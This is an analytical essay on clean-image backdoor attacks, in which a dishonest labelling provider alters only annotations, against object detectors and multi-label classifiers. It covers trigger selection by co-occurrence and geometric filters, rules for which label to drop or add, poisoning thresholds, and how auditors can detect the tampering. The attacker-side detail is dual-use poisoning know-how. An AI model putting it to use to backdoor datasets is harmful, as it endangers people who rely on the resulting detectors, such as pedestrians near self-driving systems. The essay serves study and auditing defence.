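A co-occurrence graph links two objects in the same picture whether they touch or are at opposite ends of it. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) makes the objects' relative position part of the trigger. The attack targets object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its category. The training annotations contain the same kind of boxes, so an attacker can find arrangements that match the trigger without looking at the images. As in Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker changes only annotations and does not control training.

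The attacker starts with a category to attack, Cₛ, and ranks every other category, Cᵣ, by how closely it interacts with Cₛ. The score is

J(Cᵣ) = N(IoU > 0)/N(total) + mean IoU

where N(total) is the number of pairs formed by an object of each category, and N(IoU > 0) is the number of those whose boxes overlap. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that don't touch and 1 for identical boxes, so J lies between 0 and 2.

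The first term is often much larger than the second. In a set of portraits, a tie might always lie inside the person's box but take up only 2 percent of it. J would then be 1.02, with 1 coming from the share of overlapping pairs and 0.02 from the mean IoU. J also doesn't account for the number of pairs. A category that appeared with a person only twice, overlapping both times, would score above 1 but provide almost no training examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the attacker inspect the dataset for arrangements that occur often.

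They chose a person holding an umbrella overhead, the same scene that Lin and colleagues had used in 2020. Their filter accepts a person and an umbrella only if the boxes meet three conditions, with vertical positions measured down from the top of the image:

- umbrella top < person top < umbrella bottom
- umbrella left < person left < umbrella right
- umbrella left < person right < umbrella right

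The top of the person's box must therefore fall between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's box must fit within the umbrella's width. Suppose the umbrella's box runs from 100 to 300 pixels across and from 50 to 130 down. A person whose box runs from 150 to 250 across and starts 90 pixels down passes. If the person stretches out an arm as far as 320, the pair fails. A folded umbrella on the ground also fails, because the person's head is above it. Boxes don't record depth, so someone standing several metres behind an open parasol could pass without holding anything.

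The filter selected 1,779 of MS-COCO's 118,287 training images (1.5 percent), which contained 3,645 qualifying pairs. Zhao and colleagues either changed the label of each qualifying person to "stop sign" or deleted the person's annotation, to make the detector misclassify or miss people under umbrellas. Other people in the same picture kept their correct labels, so the model could learn from a single image both the false rule and when it didn't apply.

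### Results on nine videos

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLO-V3 and YOLO-V8, and tested them on nine videos shot with a phone. In six, the umbrella stayed overhead while the lighting, distance or viewing angle changed. In the other three, people moved the umbrella in and out of the trigger position. The table gives average percentages of frames. A false activation is an attack on a person whose position does not meet the conditions.

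| Test | YOLO-V3, misclassified | YOLO-V3, disappeared | YOLO-V8, misclassified | YOLO-V8, disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, steady position (6 videos) | 99.67 | 99.66 | 99.18 | 98.80 |
| Success, changing position (3 videos) | 97.96 | 95.38 | 96.56 | 95.94 |
| False activation (same 3 videos) | 1.13 | 0.47 | 3.92 | 1.62 |

YOLO-V8 did worse than average in one video, the ninth, where it misclassified the person in 10.99 percent of the frames that should not have triggered the backdoor. Most of the errors in that video occurred when the boxes only just met or just missed a condition. A trigger based on an object's position is more precise than one based on its presence, but less stable near the threshold, because an umbrella's box shifts by a few pixels as the umbrella tilts, while its presence doesn't change.

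The attack could also affect both objects. When Zhao and colleagues relabelled the person as a stop sign and the umbrella as a boat, YOLO-V3 made both errors in 99.99 percent of trigger frames on average. Making the detector miss both objects worked 95.41 percent of the time. None of the three defences they tested exposed the backdoor.

The success rates are less certain than they look. Zhao and colleagues recorded 17,100 frames at 60 frames a second, less than five minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The three videos with changing positions involved only two people and two umbrellas. All the tests used the same trigger, so they don't show whether a high J predicts a successful attack on other pairs.

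The stated minimum poisoning rate is based on similarly narrow evidence. Zhao and colleagues say the attack works only if more than 0.9 percent of the training images are poisoned, about 1,065 images in MS-COCO, and that an attacker with fewer poisoned images should redesign the trigger. They found this threshold with YOLO-V3 on one video. Lin and colleagues had some success with a related trigger at about 0.7 percent, though they controlled the training. The 0.9 percent figure is therefore a guide for this trigger and detector, and an auditor should not treat rarer arrangements as safe.

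YOLO-V3 makes predictions on several grids. Its 40 × 40 grid responded to the trigger, a person under an umbrella, but its finer 80 × 80 grid did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each cell of the finer grid covers too little of the picture to take in both objects. If so, objects that are far apart would make weaker triggers even if they often appear together, and neither support nor centrality accounts for the distance between them.

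### What each method optimises

The three methods can choose different triggers from the same annotations because they reward different things.

| Method | What it favours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Support filtering | A combination that is neither too rare nor too common | Size and position of the objects |
| Centrality | One object that appears often with many categories | Triples and longer combinations |
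| Geometric filtering | A particular arrangement of two objects | Arrangements the attacker did not think to define |

In the invented dataset, an attacker with a support window of 3 to 8 percent could choose person + car + traffic light, which appears in 60 images. An attacker who ranked objects by centrality would choose person or, after excluding people, car. The pair person + car appears in 250 images, too many for the support window, but a condition on the objects' positions could make it usable. If the person's box overlapped the car's in 50 of those images, "person overlapping car" would have a support of 5 percent and fit the window.

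Unlike relabelling 50 of the 250 images at random, this would not give the model contradictory examples, because the 200 untouched images show the objects in other positions.

A program could also combine the methods by adding an extra label, such as "person overlapping car", to each matching image and then running an ordinary itemset search.

### Running the searches as an auditor

An auditor can run all three searches on the annotations without training a model. Support filtering and centrality need only the list of categories in each image. The co-occurrence graph for the 483 categories of Open Images has at most 116,403 edges, few enough for an ordinary computer to count. Wenger and colleagues' public code builds the graph and ranks the objects. Their method can also start from a particular class, which helps an auditor who knows which errors would be most harmful.

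J and the geometric filter also need bounding boxes. MS-COCO and Pascal VOC provide them, but many multi-label datasets do not, and text has no direct equivalent. The auditor must also decide which arrangements to look for. With 80 categories and six simple relations, such as above, inside and overlapping, there are 37,920 conditions for ordered pairs of different categories. A program can easily count these, but an attacker can define others by slightly moving the limits of a condition.

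When a dataset has only one label per image, the auditor needs another source for the missing labels. An existing recognition model can supply them without new training, as one did for ImageNet, but its errors then enter the graph. Wenger and colleagues labelled 20 images by hand and found that, at their chosen confidence threshold, the model had predicted 14 false labels and missed 16 objects. Such a model is still useful for an audit because its labels do not come from the provider under suspicion.

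A single ranking of objects is not enough to narrow the audit, because an auditor who checks only the most central objects could miss an effective trigger. Umbrella is not among the usable triggers that the centrality indices found in Open Images, but an umbrella in the right position was a highly effective trigger on MS-COCO.

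## Choosing which label to change

Once an attacker has a trigger, they decide which label to falsify in the images that contain it. With a three-label trigger in MS-COCO, the attacker can drop any of the three labels (object disappearing), add any of the other 77 (object appearing), or replace one of the three with one of the 77 (object misclassification). That makes 311 possible changes. Chen and colleagues choose among them by how closely each label is related to the trigger.

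### The rule for dropping and adding labels

To make an object disappear, Chen and colleagues recommend dropping the trigger label least related to the others, because an inspector is least likely to notice its absence. To make an object appear, they recommend adding the label outside the trigger that is most related to it, because that object would seem plausible in the scene. For misclassification, the attacker makes both changes. Chen's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor in Deep Learning* (2025), gives the same rule.

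The rule is meant to conceal the attack, regardless of how much harm the attack does. The trigger of person, car and traffic light comes from a self-driving scenario, and the rule drops the traffic light, even though failing to see the pedestrian might be worse. An attacker who wants to cause a particular accident could ignore the rule, so an auditor can't assume that the changed label is the one the rule selects.

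### How Algorithm 2 changes the labels

Algorithm 2 takes the correctly annotated dataset, the trigger and the type of attack. It chooses the target label, then goes through the dataset once. If an image's labels include every label in the trigger, the algorithm makes the chosen change. Otherwise it copies the annotation unchanged. An annotation records only whether a category is present, so one change to the "traffic light" entry applies to every traffic light in the picture.

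The printed pseudocode is incomplete. Its function for selecting the target label takes only the trigger as input, although the rule depends on label counts from the dataset. The pseudocode also stores only one target label, but misclassification requires two, one to remove and one to add.

In an appearing attack, some annotations that match the trigger stay the same. For example, adding "truck" changes nothing if the picture is already labeled "truck". The poisoning rate can therefore be lower than the trigger's support.

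### A probability that is always 1

Chen and colleagues measure relatedness by the conditional probability P(A|B), where A is the appearance of the candidate label and B is the appearance of the trigger. For a label outside the trigger, this is the share of trigger images that also contain the label. They use the same formula to rank the labels inside the trigger, but it cannot rank them because every trigger image contains all of them. If the trigger is a person, a car and a traffic light, the probability is 1 for each.

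They probably meant the leave-one-out probability, which is the probability that one label of the trigger is present, given that all its other labels are. For a label i in a trigger T, it is

p(i) = support(T) / support(T without i)

In the invented 1,000-image dataset, 60 images contain a person, a car and a traffic light. The table gives the leave-one-out probability of each label and the effect of dropping that label from all 60 images.

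| Label dropped | Leave-one-out probability | Images with the label, before and after | Share of the label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 60/250 = 0.24 | 120 → 60 | 50% |
| Person | 60/90 = 0.67 | 600 → 540 | 10% |
| Car | 60/70 = 0.86 | 400 → 340 | 15% |

The traffic light has the lowest probability, so the attacker drops it, as Chen and colleagues did on MS-COCO. With a two-label trigger, the formula always selects the rarer label. On Pascal VOC, fewer images contain cars than people, so the formula selects the car, which is the label Chen and colleagues dropped.

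The numerator is the same for every label in the trigger, so the label with the lowest probability is the one whose removal leaves the most common combination. In the example, 250 images contain a person and a car, and 190 of these have no traffic light, so a falsified annotation looks like many genuine ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar imbalance in MS-COCO made ML-GCN, which uses a graph of links between labels, more vulnerable than ML-Decoder, but they did not test this explanation.

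Their choices on the two image benchmarks do not prove that they used the leave-one-out formula, because dropping the rarest label would probably have given the same answers. The two methods differ when a common label seldom appears with the rest of the trigger. Suppose a dataset full of people has 90 images with a fork and a knife, 30 with a person and a fork, and 30 with a person and a knife, and each count includes the 25 images with all three. The leave-one-out probability is 0.28 for the person and 0.83 for both the fork and the knife, so an attacker using the formula would drop the person, even though it is the most common of the three labels.

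The experiment on newswire stories follows neither method. If the annotations follow the hierarchy of its three nested topics, only the narrowest, M141, can have a leave-one-out probability below 1. Both methods would therefore drop M141, but Chen and colleagues dropped MCAT, the broadest. Removing MCAT leaves stories labeled with a subtopic but not the broad topic above it, which a program could detect from the labels alone.

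### Choosing a label to add

For labels outside the trigger, P(A|B) can be used as printed. In the example, 12 of the 60 trigger images also contain a truck, which gives 12/60 = 0.20, and none contains a dog. The attacker therefore adds "truck". Only the 48 images without that label need to change, so the poisoning rate is 4.8 percent instead of 6 percent. Choosing a label that is often already present reduces the number of false annotations.

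It also favours labels that are common throughout the dataset. Suppose the trigger were the combination of "car" and "truck", which appear together in 60 images. Of these, 35 contain a person (0.58) and 18 contain a traffic light (0.30), so the attacker would add "person". But 60 percent of all images contain a person, so a car and a truck do not make a person more likely. They make a traffic light 2.5 times as likely, because only 12 percent of all images contain one.

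To find the most closely associated label, an attacker could divide P(A|B) by the label's overall frequency, a ratio that data miners call lift. The attacker would then add "traffic light", which would require 42 false annotations instead of 25. Which label is better depends on whether the attacker cares more about making few changes or about adding an object typical of the scene.

Neither measure accounts for what the objects look like. Chen and colleagues illustrate misclassification with a street scene in which the label "truck" replaces "car". In their experiment, "truck" replaces "traffic light", as their rule requires. An annotator might well mistake a car for a truck, but is unlikely to mistake a traffic light for one. The illustration therefore shows the more believable mistake, even though the rule would keep "car", which has the highest leave-one-out probability in the example.

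### Whether the changes look like ordinary mistakes

Chen and colleagues base their claim that the false labels would pass for ordinary mistakes on the 30 percent error rate estimated for Google's emotions dataset. That dataset consists of Reddit comments, and reasonable people can disagree about the emotion in a comment. They are less likely to disagree about whether a traffic light is present, though they may overlook a small one. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how often annotators miss traffic lights.

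On a single image, the claim is most convincing for object disappearing. A reviewer can check the street scene's five labels by looking for each object. To find a missing label, the reviewer also has to consider the other 75 MS-COCO categories. The appearing and misclassification attacks are easier to catch in a spot check because the false label, such as "truck", is among those the reviewer checks first.

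Over the whole dataset, the claim fails even for omissions. If honest annotators overlooked 30 percent of traffic lights, each independently of the others, the probability that they would miss the light in all 60 trigger images would be 0.3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³². In the falsified example, all 60 trigger images lack the traffic-light label, while the 60 images that show a traffic light but not both a person and a car keep it.

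An auditor would not need to find all 60. About one in four images labelled with a person and a car contains a traffic light, so relabelling 21 of them should turn up about five. Under the same assumption, the probability that all five would be missing from the provider's labels is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. The auditor would need to look at the pictures, and would first need a reason to examine scenes with a person and a car.

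The rule also makes the attack more visible in one way, because the label whose absence looks most natural in an annotation is often the rarest in the trigger, and dropping it removes a larger share of its examples than dropping another label would. In the table above, the attack removes half of the traffic light labels, while dropping "car" would remove 15 percent of the car labels. Adding "truck" to the trigger images would raise the number of truck labels from 80 to 128. An auditor with an independent estimate of how common each category is could notice either change.

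Xu and colleagues found a related difference between random and deliberate errors in their own attack on single-label images. A model had low confidence in randomly wrong labels, because it could not learn a consistent rule from them, but high confidence in the poisoned labels, which did follow a rule. This helps an attacker evade software that flags only low-confidence labels, but it also makes the difference between deliberate errors and ordinary mistakes measurable. The same may hold for label combinations, which their experiment did not test.

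### Adding a truck or swapping one in

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested the appearing and misclassification attacks on MS-COCO, training one ML-Decoder model for each. They used the combination of person, car and traffic light as the trigger for both, and they report that it made up 1.4 percent of the training data, compared with 1.5 percent in their main experiments. The appearing attack added "truck", which they identified as the category most related to the trigger. The misclassification attack replaced "traffic light" with "truck".

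They plotted mAP and attack success rate during training and described both as satisfactory, but gave no figures in the text. They also did not report how often a clean model makes the same errors, or test either attack on ML-GCN or Pascal VOC. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for object disappearing, for which they reported success rates and clean-model errors on three datasets and two models.

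The appearing attack is harder to score because some trigger images already contain a real truck. In the 1,000-image example, a fifth of them do. If all trigger images counted, a perfect model with no backdoor would have a 20 percent attack success rate by recognising those trucks. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues kept only the images that a clean model gets right, but this would not solve the problem because correctly recognised trucks would remain. They would have to exclude images that contain a truck, and they do not mention doing so.

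Misclassification is ambiguous in a different way, because a model might stop reporting the traffic light without reporting a truck, or report a truck while still reporting the light. Chen and colleagues define success by the model's output on "the target category" and do not specify whether both errors must occur. A useful result would give the percentage of images in which the model misses the light, the percentage in which it reports a truck, and the percentage in which it does both.

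Zhao and colleagues changed only labels and made models misclassify objects, with success rates of about 99 percent. But they attacked object detectors, using a trigger that depended on the position of an umbrella, so their results cannot substitute for the missing figures.

The rule for choosing the target label is also largely untested. Chen and colleagues present their disappearing experiments as an evaluation of the rule, but report only which labels they selected. They give no results for dropping the person or the car from the MS-COCO trigger, or for adding a label less related than "truck". They also did not ask reviewers to look for the false labels. Without these tests, it is unclear whether the rule makes the attack stronger, harder to notice, or neither.

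## What makes the backdoor easy or hard to learn

Chen and colleagues trained six models on poisoned image data, and each model applied the false rule in at least 85 percent of the test images the researchers counted. They also varied the trigger's length and the number of relabelled images to find out which combinations a model learns most easily.

### Success rates on Pascal VOC and MS-COCO

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues dropped "car" from the two-label trigger on both editions of Pascal VOC and "traffic light" from the three-label trigger on MS-COCO. They trained one ML-Decoder model and one ML-GCN model on each dataset. ML-Decoder uses attention to find the image features for each label, while ML-GCN relies on a graph of related labels.

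In the table, the clean model's error is the percentage of trigger images in which a model trained on correct labels missed the target object. The two attack success rates (ASR) come from the poisoned models.

| Dataset | Model | Clean model's error | ASR, best-mAP model | Highest ASR during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-Decoder | 9.4 | 88.1 | 91.0 |
| VOC 2007 | ML-GCN | 23.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
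| VOC 2012 | ML-Decoder | 10.4 | 85.5 | 91.9 |
| VOC 2012 | ML-GCN | 27.8 | 85.0 | 98.0 |
| MS-COCO | ML-Decoder | 9.6 | 89.1 | 95.0 |
| MS-COCO | ML-GCN | 36.6 | 96.1 | 98.2 |

Chen and colleagues calculated the ASR only on images in which the clean model had found the target object, to exclude ordinary mistakes. The success rates for ML-GCN and ML-Decoder therefore refer to different sets of images. On MS-COCO, the clean ML-GCN found the light in 63.4 percent of the trigger images, and the poisoned one missed it in 96.1 percent of those, so the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 61 percent of all trigger images. For ML-Decoder the figure is 81 percent. Chen and colleagues call ML-GCN more vulnerable, but ML-Decoder lost more correct answers because its clean version had found the object in more images. The same is true on VOC 2007 (80 percent for ML-Decoder and 72 for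 ML-GCN) and VOC 2012 (77 and 61).

The baseline is above zero even when only these images are counted, because a second clean model, trained separately, would miss some objects that the first had found. Chen and colleagues did not report how often this happens. Such misses could hardly explain success rates near 90 percent, but they could account for part of a gap of a few percentage points, as could chance differences between training runs.

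Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out images peaks, so the best-mAP column is closer to what a customer would deploy. For ML-GCN on VOC 2012, the stopping point made a difference of 13 points. Chen and colleagues chose the stopping point using correctly labelled images. A customer who bought all the labels from the dishonest provider would have the same false labels in the held-out set, so choosing the model that scored best on that set would slightly favour the backdoor.

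Stopping training earlier would probably not prevent the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues trained ML-Decoder on MS-COCO, the ASR levelled off at the same epoch (one pass through the training data) as the mAP. The model started from a pretrained network and had already reached an mAP of 80 percent after the first epoch. It could probably recognise people, cars and traffic lights from the start, and only had to learn a false link between them. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes a defence based on differences in weight convergence, so the false link may still be detectable during training.

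### Why longer triggers work less well

Chen and colleagues found that the ASR fell as triggers got longer. They tested five triggers from MS-COCO, one of each length from two to six labels. For each trigger they used 280 images, about 0.35 percent of the training set, and trained ML-Decoder on the resulting data. They reported the rates only in a chart.

They attribute the decline to images that contain only part of the trigger combination. These images keep their correct labels, so they train the model to keep predicting the target object. A trigger with more labels has more of these partial combinations.

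Only the smaller combinations of the trigger's labels that include the target label contradict the false rule. A photograph of a person and a car with no traffic light has the same label for "traffic light" whether or not the rule exists. A trigger of L labels has 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 smaller combinations that include the target, which is 1 for a pair and 31 for a set of six.

A simplified model shows why this makes learning harder. Suppose a visible traffic light adds b to the score for "traffic light", each of the trigger's m other objects subtracts d, and the model reports the light if the total is above zero. The model must report the light when one of the other objects is missing, so b − (m − 1)d > 0, but must not report it when they are all present, so b − md < 0. The value of d that keeps both totals as far from zero as possible is 2b/(2m − 1), which puts each total b/(2m − 1) from zero.

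| Trigger length | Smaller combinations that include the target | Greatest distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | b |
| 3 | 3 | b/3 |
| 4 | 7 | b/5 |
| 5 | 15 | b/7 |
| 6 | 31 | b/9 |

For a pair, the model only has to detect one other object, but for six labels it has to distinguish five other objects from four, and missing one can change the result. Neural networks can combine features in more complex ways than addition, so real models will not follow these fractions exactly.

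The number of smaller combinations matters less than the number of images that contain them. In the invented 1,000-image dataset, 60 images show a person, a car and a traffic light. If an attacker drops the label "traffic light" from those 60, 40 near misses remain, which show the light with only one of the other two objects. Dropping "person" instead would leave 200 near misses, and dropping "car" would leave 220, because 190 images show a person and a car without a light.

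Dropping the least related label, which Chen and colleagues recommend for concealment, may therefore also make the backdoor easier to learn. They did not test this, but it would be easy to check by poisoning the same 60 images in all three ways.

They also removed little-used neurons from a poisoned model and saw the result as further support for their explanation. The ASR rose, perhaps because some of those neurons had learned from the near misses. But mAP also fell, and a damaged model would miss more traffic lights with or without a backdoor.

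The length experiment is weak evidence because it used one trigger per length, and the categories changed along with the length. Six categories appear together only in crowded scenes, where objects tend to be small or partly hidden. The longer triggers may have failed because the model could not detect every object in them.

The choice of categories strongly affects the ASR even when support is nearly constant. When Xu and colleagues reran the attack on Pascal VOC in 2025, using every combination with 4 to 6 percent support, the ASR had a standard deviation of 13 to 14 points. If triggers on MS-COCO vary as much, the difference between two triggers chosen at random would have a standard deviation of about 18 to 20 points, whatever their length. Still, if length had no effect, five independent results would fall at every step only 1 time in 120, so the trend is probably real, but the experiment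 cannot separate the effect of length from that of crowding.

It is also unclear whether each combination occurred in about 280 images or whether Chen and colleagues relabelled 280 out of a larger number. If they relabelled only some of the images, the rest would have contradicted the false rule. Shorter combinations tend to be more common, so this would have hurt the short triggers most and could not explain why they did better.

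A stronger test would use many triggers of each length, with similar object sizes and the same number of relabelled images. Researchers could equalise the numbers by removing surplus trigger images from the training set, but a labelling provider cannot remove images.

### How many false labels are enough

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose five triggers of the same length that matched different numbers of images. The ASR rose smoothly with the poisoning rate, while mAP stayed about the same. They concluded that a poisoning rate of 1.5 percent was enough for an effective attack.

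Each rate again had its own trigger, so the categories changed along with the rate. Common combinations may also be easier to learn for other reasons, such as consisting of large objects that the model has seen many times. The smooth rise across five triggers makes it likely that the number of images matters, but it does not establish 1.5 percent as a threshold for other combinations.

Percentages also aren't directly comparable across datasets. On MS-COCO, 1.5 percent meant about 1,200 false labels. VOC 2012 has about 11,000 images, so 5 percent meant at most 550 false labels, and fewer if part of the dataset was set aside for testing. Yet ML-Decoder's ASR was only 3.6 points lower on VOC 2012. An auditor who dismisses every combination below a fixed percentage could miss an effective trigger, particularly if its target label is rare and few correct examples contradict the false rule.

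A model needs fewer false labels to learn the backdoor when images with the trigger are easier to distinguish from those without it, a property Xu and colleagues call separability. Their attack on single-label data trains a generative network to find a natural feature, such as a background colour, that clearly divides the images. It then relabels the training images in which that feature is strongest.

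For comparison, they relabelled the darkest images instead. With 1 percent of the labels changed on CIFAR-10, the learned feature gave an ASR of 100 percent and darkness gave 42.9 percent. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the figures were 96.7 and 28.7 percent. The two versions also added the trigger to test images in different ways, so the choice of training images may not explain the whole difference.

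The model also learned this attack faster than BadNets, which uses a visible patch. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate came close to 100 percent after four epochs, while BadNets took 11. A trigger made from natural features is therefore not necessarily harder to learn than an artificial one.

These results suggest that an attacker choosing a label combination would do better with large, easily recognised objects, even if another combination has higher support. An auditor with bounding boxes could rank the candidate combinations in a support window by the size of their smallest object. No published experiment appears to have tested this ranking.

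### Relabelling only some of the trigger images

If a provider relabels only some of the trigger images, the rest contradict the false rule. A short calculation shows how an ideal model would respond.

Suppose the attacker picks a share q of the trigger images at random and drops "traffic light" from their labels. Nothing in the images shows which ones the attacker picked. If p is the probability that the model gives for the light, its average loss on these images under cross-entropy, a standard training loss, is

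−(1 − q) log p − q log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1 − q, so the model assigns probability q to the attacker's answer, that there is no light. If it reports a label whenever p is at least 0.5, it omits the light only when q is above 0.5. An ideal model would therefore always report the light when q is 49 percent and always omit it when q is 51 percent.

In the invented dataset, 250 images show a person and a car. If an attacker removes the "car" label from only 60 of them, q = 0.24 and the ideal model still predicts "car". If the attacker instead removes it from all 60 images that show a person, a car and a traffic light, q = 1. The poisoning rate is 6 percent in both cases, but only the second attack succeeds.

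A customer could use this threshold by dividing the images at random among three labelling firms, so that one dishonest firm could change only about a third of the trigger images. An auditor could also help by correcting only some of the changed labels. If the attacker had relabelled all 1,200 trigger images in MS-COCO, correcting more than 600 of them at random would bring q below one half.

Annotators' honest mistakes reduce the share of images the attacker needs to change. If the attacker changes a share q of the images and annotators overlook a share h of the traffic lights in these scenes, the label is missing with probability q + (1 − q)h. If h is 10 percent, the attacker needs to change only about 44 percent of the images.

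The developer's choices can also make partial relabelling harder. Most labels are absent from most images, so a developer may give present labels more weight in the loss. If a present label counts twice as much as an absent one, the attacker needs q above two thirds. With equal weights, lowering the threshold for reporting a label to 0.3 would mean the attacker needs q above 0.7.

Real training differs from this ideal in several ways:

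- The predicted probability varies from image to image, so the ASR rises gradually. If the predictions had a normal distribution around 1 − q with a standard deviation of 0.2, the attack would succeed in 31 percent of trigger images at q = 0.4 and in 69 percent at q = 0.6.
- Large networks can memorise individual labels, and are often more confident than their accuracy justifies. A new image may then get the answer of the training image it most resembles, rather than the average.
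- The attacker need not choose at random. If all the relabelled scenes show the objects in one arrangement, the model can learn a narrower trigger for which q is 1.
- The attacker may strengthen the trigger at test time.

In one test by Xu and colleagues, the attacker could see only 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set and changed a fraction of those labels, so most images with the trigger feature must have kept their correct labels. The ASR was still 90.3 percent, although it was only 68.2 percent on CIFAR-100. They think the attack works because the generated test images show the feature more strongly than the relabelled training images do. Dividing the work among several firms may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can alter test images.

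No one appears to have published a test of partial relabelling with label combinations, so the threshold in real multi-label models is unknown.

The same calculation applies when the model cannot detect one of the trigger's objects. If it cannot detect people in the invented dataset, it cannot distinguish the 60 relabelled scenes from the 30 that show a car and a traffic light without a person. The traffic light label is missing from 60 of these 90 images, or 67 percent, so the ideal model omits the label for all of them. The attack still works, but it is also triggered when no person is present. If the model cannot detect cars instead, the label is missing from 60 of 70 images, or 86 percent.

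These shares are the leave-one-out probabilities of "person" and "car". When a label's probability is close to 1, the model can get nearly all the training labels right without detecting the object, so the label adds little to the trigger. When the probability is below one half, the attack depends on the model detecting that object.

### A news trigger that amounts to one topic

Chen and colleagues' test on newswire stories is an extreme case because its three labels, M141, M14 and MCAT, are nested topics. With MCAT as the label to drop and a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the ASR was 91.6 percent on TextRCNN, a neural text classifier, with its default settings.

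*RCV1* (Lewis, Yang and colleagues, 2004) describes how Reuters assigned these topics. Editors had to choose the most specific topic that applied, and all the broader topics above it had to be added too, usually by software. The topic codes define the hierarchy. To find the topic above a given one, a user removes characters from the end of its code until another valid code remains, treating MCAT as M. The topic above M141 is therefore M14, and the topic above M14 is MCAT, because M1 is not a valid code.

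The annotations almost always follow this hierarchy. Lewis and colleagues found that 14,786 stories, or 1.8 percent of the original collection, lacked at least one broader topic. They added the 25,402 missing labels in a corrected version, RCV1-v2. M141 alone selects exactly the same stories as the three-label combination in RCV1-v2, and at most slightly more in the original. Chen and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

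To learn the backdoor, the model therefore only has to recognise M141 stories and stop reporting MCAT for them. The result still shows that a text model can learn to report a narrow topic while leaving out the broad one that contains it. Chen and colleagues did not report how often a clean model makes this error in the same test, though it presumably does so rarely.

This attack would also be easy to undo. Lewis and colleagues' correction adds every missing broader topic, so applying it to the poisoned data would restore MCAT to all the altered stories.

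A better test of longer triggers would combine topics from different branches, such as one from markets and one from government and social affairs. Neither topic would imply the other, so stories with only one of them would provide the near misses that make image triggers harder to learn.

### A television pasted onto a car

The experiment with pasted televisions has a different weakness. Chen and colleagues used 231 photographs labelled only "car" and 83 labelled only "tvmonitor", and always pasted the television into the top left corner of the car photograph, at one ninth of the photograph's size. At a poisoning rate of 4 percent, ML-Decoder missed the car in 91.8 percent of test images made in the same way.

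The pasted televisions probably had visible edges, so the model may have learned to respond to a rectangle in the corner. The trigger would then be much like a BadNets patch. Lin and colleagues used correctly labelled joined pictures as a control, but Chen and colleagues report no similar control.

The altered images may also have been unusually easy to learn from. If the original photographs stayed in the training set with their "car" labels, the training data included pairs of pictures that were identical except for the television. A labelling provider who cannot edit images must use scenes that differ in many other ways.

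A result proved by Xu and colleagues helps to explain why success on such test images may not carry over to real photographs. For their own attack, they show that

ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε

Here δ is the model's failure rate on new images of the kind the attacker relabelled. The mismatch, ε, is the total variation distance between the distributions of those images and the ones used to trigger the backdoor. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With δ = 0.08 and ε = 0.30, the attack succeeds at least 62 percent of the time.

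The same procedure produced the pasted training and test images, so ε was probably small and the 91.8 percent mainly reflects how well the model learned the rule. For an ordinary photograph of a car beside a television, ε could be close to 1, in which case the formula would guarantee nothing.

The main experiments have a milder form of the same limitation, because the training and test scenes came from the same collections. A street filmed at night from a moving car may look very different from the MS-COCO photographs. The backdoor might still work there, but the reported success rates do not show that it would.

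## Attack success against visible loss of accuracy

A label combination occurs about as often in the customer's test images as in the training images, so a model that has learned the false rule also makes errors on the test images, which lowers its measured accuracy. In the abstract published with the AAAI conference in March 2026, Xu and colleagues describe this loss as proportional to the poisoning rate. In a revised version of the paper, they write more cautiously that higher rates go with larger losses, but that the size of the loss depends on the rule the model learns.

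On MS-COCO, about 1.5 percent of images contain a person, a car and a traffic light. The attack on ML-Decoder turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 81 percent of these images. The errors are all missed traffic lights, which can be dangerous even though they affect only 1.2 percent of all images.

The invented 1,000-image dataset shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a clean model finds 90 percent of the objects in each category, including 54 of the 60 traffic lights in trigger scenes, and a backdoored model misses 48 of those 54 but otherwise detects the same objects.

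| Measure | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light labels found | 108 of 120 (90%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Labels found, all five categories | 1,125 of 1,250 (90%) | 1,077 of 1,250 (86%) |
| Images with a new error | – | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

### The small loss on three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared six backdoored models with clean ones and concluded that a customer could hardly discover the backdoor by checking performance. The table gives the models' mAP and overall recall, which is the percentage of all labels in the test set that the model finds. The last column shows how far a single category's average precision would have fallen if that category accounted for the whole loss of mAP.

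| Dataset | Model | mAP, clean → backdoored | Overall recall, clean → backdoored | Loss if confined to one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-Decoder | 95.2 → 93.7 | 92.4 → 87.8 | 30 points |
| VOC 2007 | ML-GCN | 90.8 → 89.9 | 83.2 → 80.7 | 18 points |
| VOC 2012 | ML-Decoder | 95.0 → 93.5 | 92.7 → 90.1 | 30 points |
| VOC 2012 | ML-GCN | 90.1 → 89.2 | 86.3 → 85.0 | 18 points |
| MS-COCO | ML-Decoder | 90.0 → 89.5 | 83.6 → 84.4 | 40 points |
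| MS-COCO | ML-GCN | 82.6 → 82.3 | 73.9 → 74.1 | 24 points |

The last column is the loss of mAP multiplied by the number of categories, 20 for Pascal VOC and 80 for MS-COCO. A half-point drop on MS-COCO could therefore come entirely from a 40-point drop for traffic lights. Chen and colleagues did not publish scores for single categories, so the loss may instead be spread over many categories or partly reflect chance differences between training runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since all six models lost accuracy.

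On Pascal VOC, overall recall shows the loss of accuracy more clearly than mAP does. ML-Decoder's recall on VOC 2007 fell by 4.6 points, three times as much as its mAP, while its overall precision rose from 91.8 to 93.1. This pattern is expected of a model that leaves objects out. On MS-COCO, which has a rarer trigger and four times as many categories, recall rose slightly.

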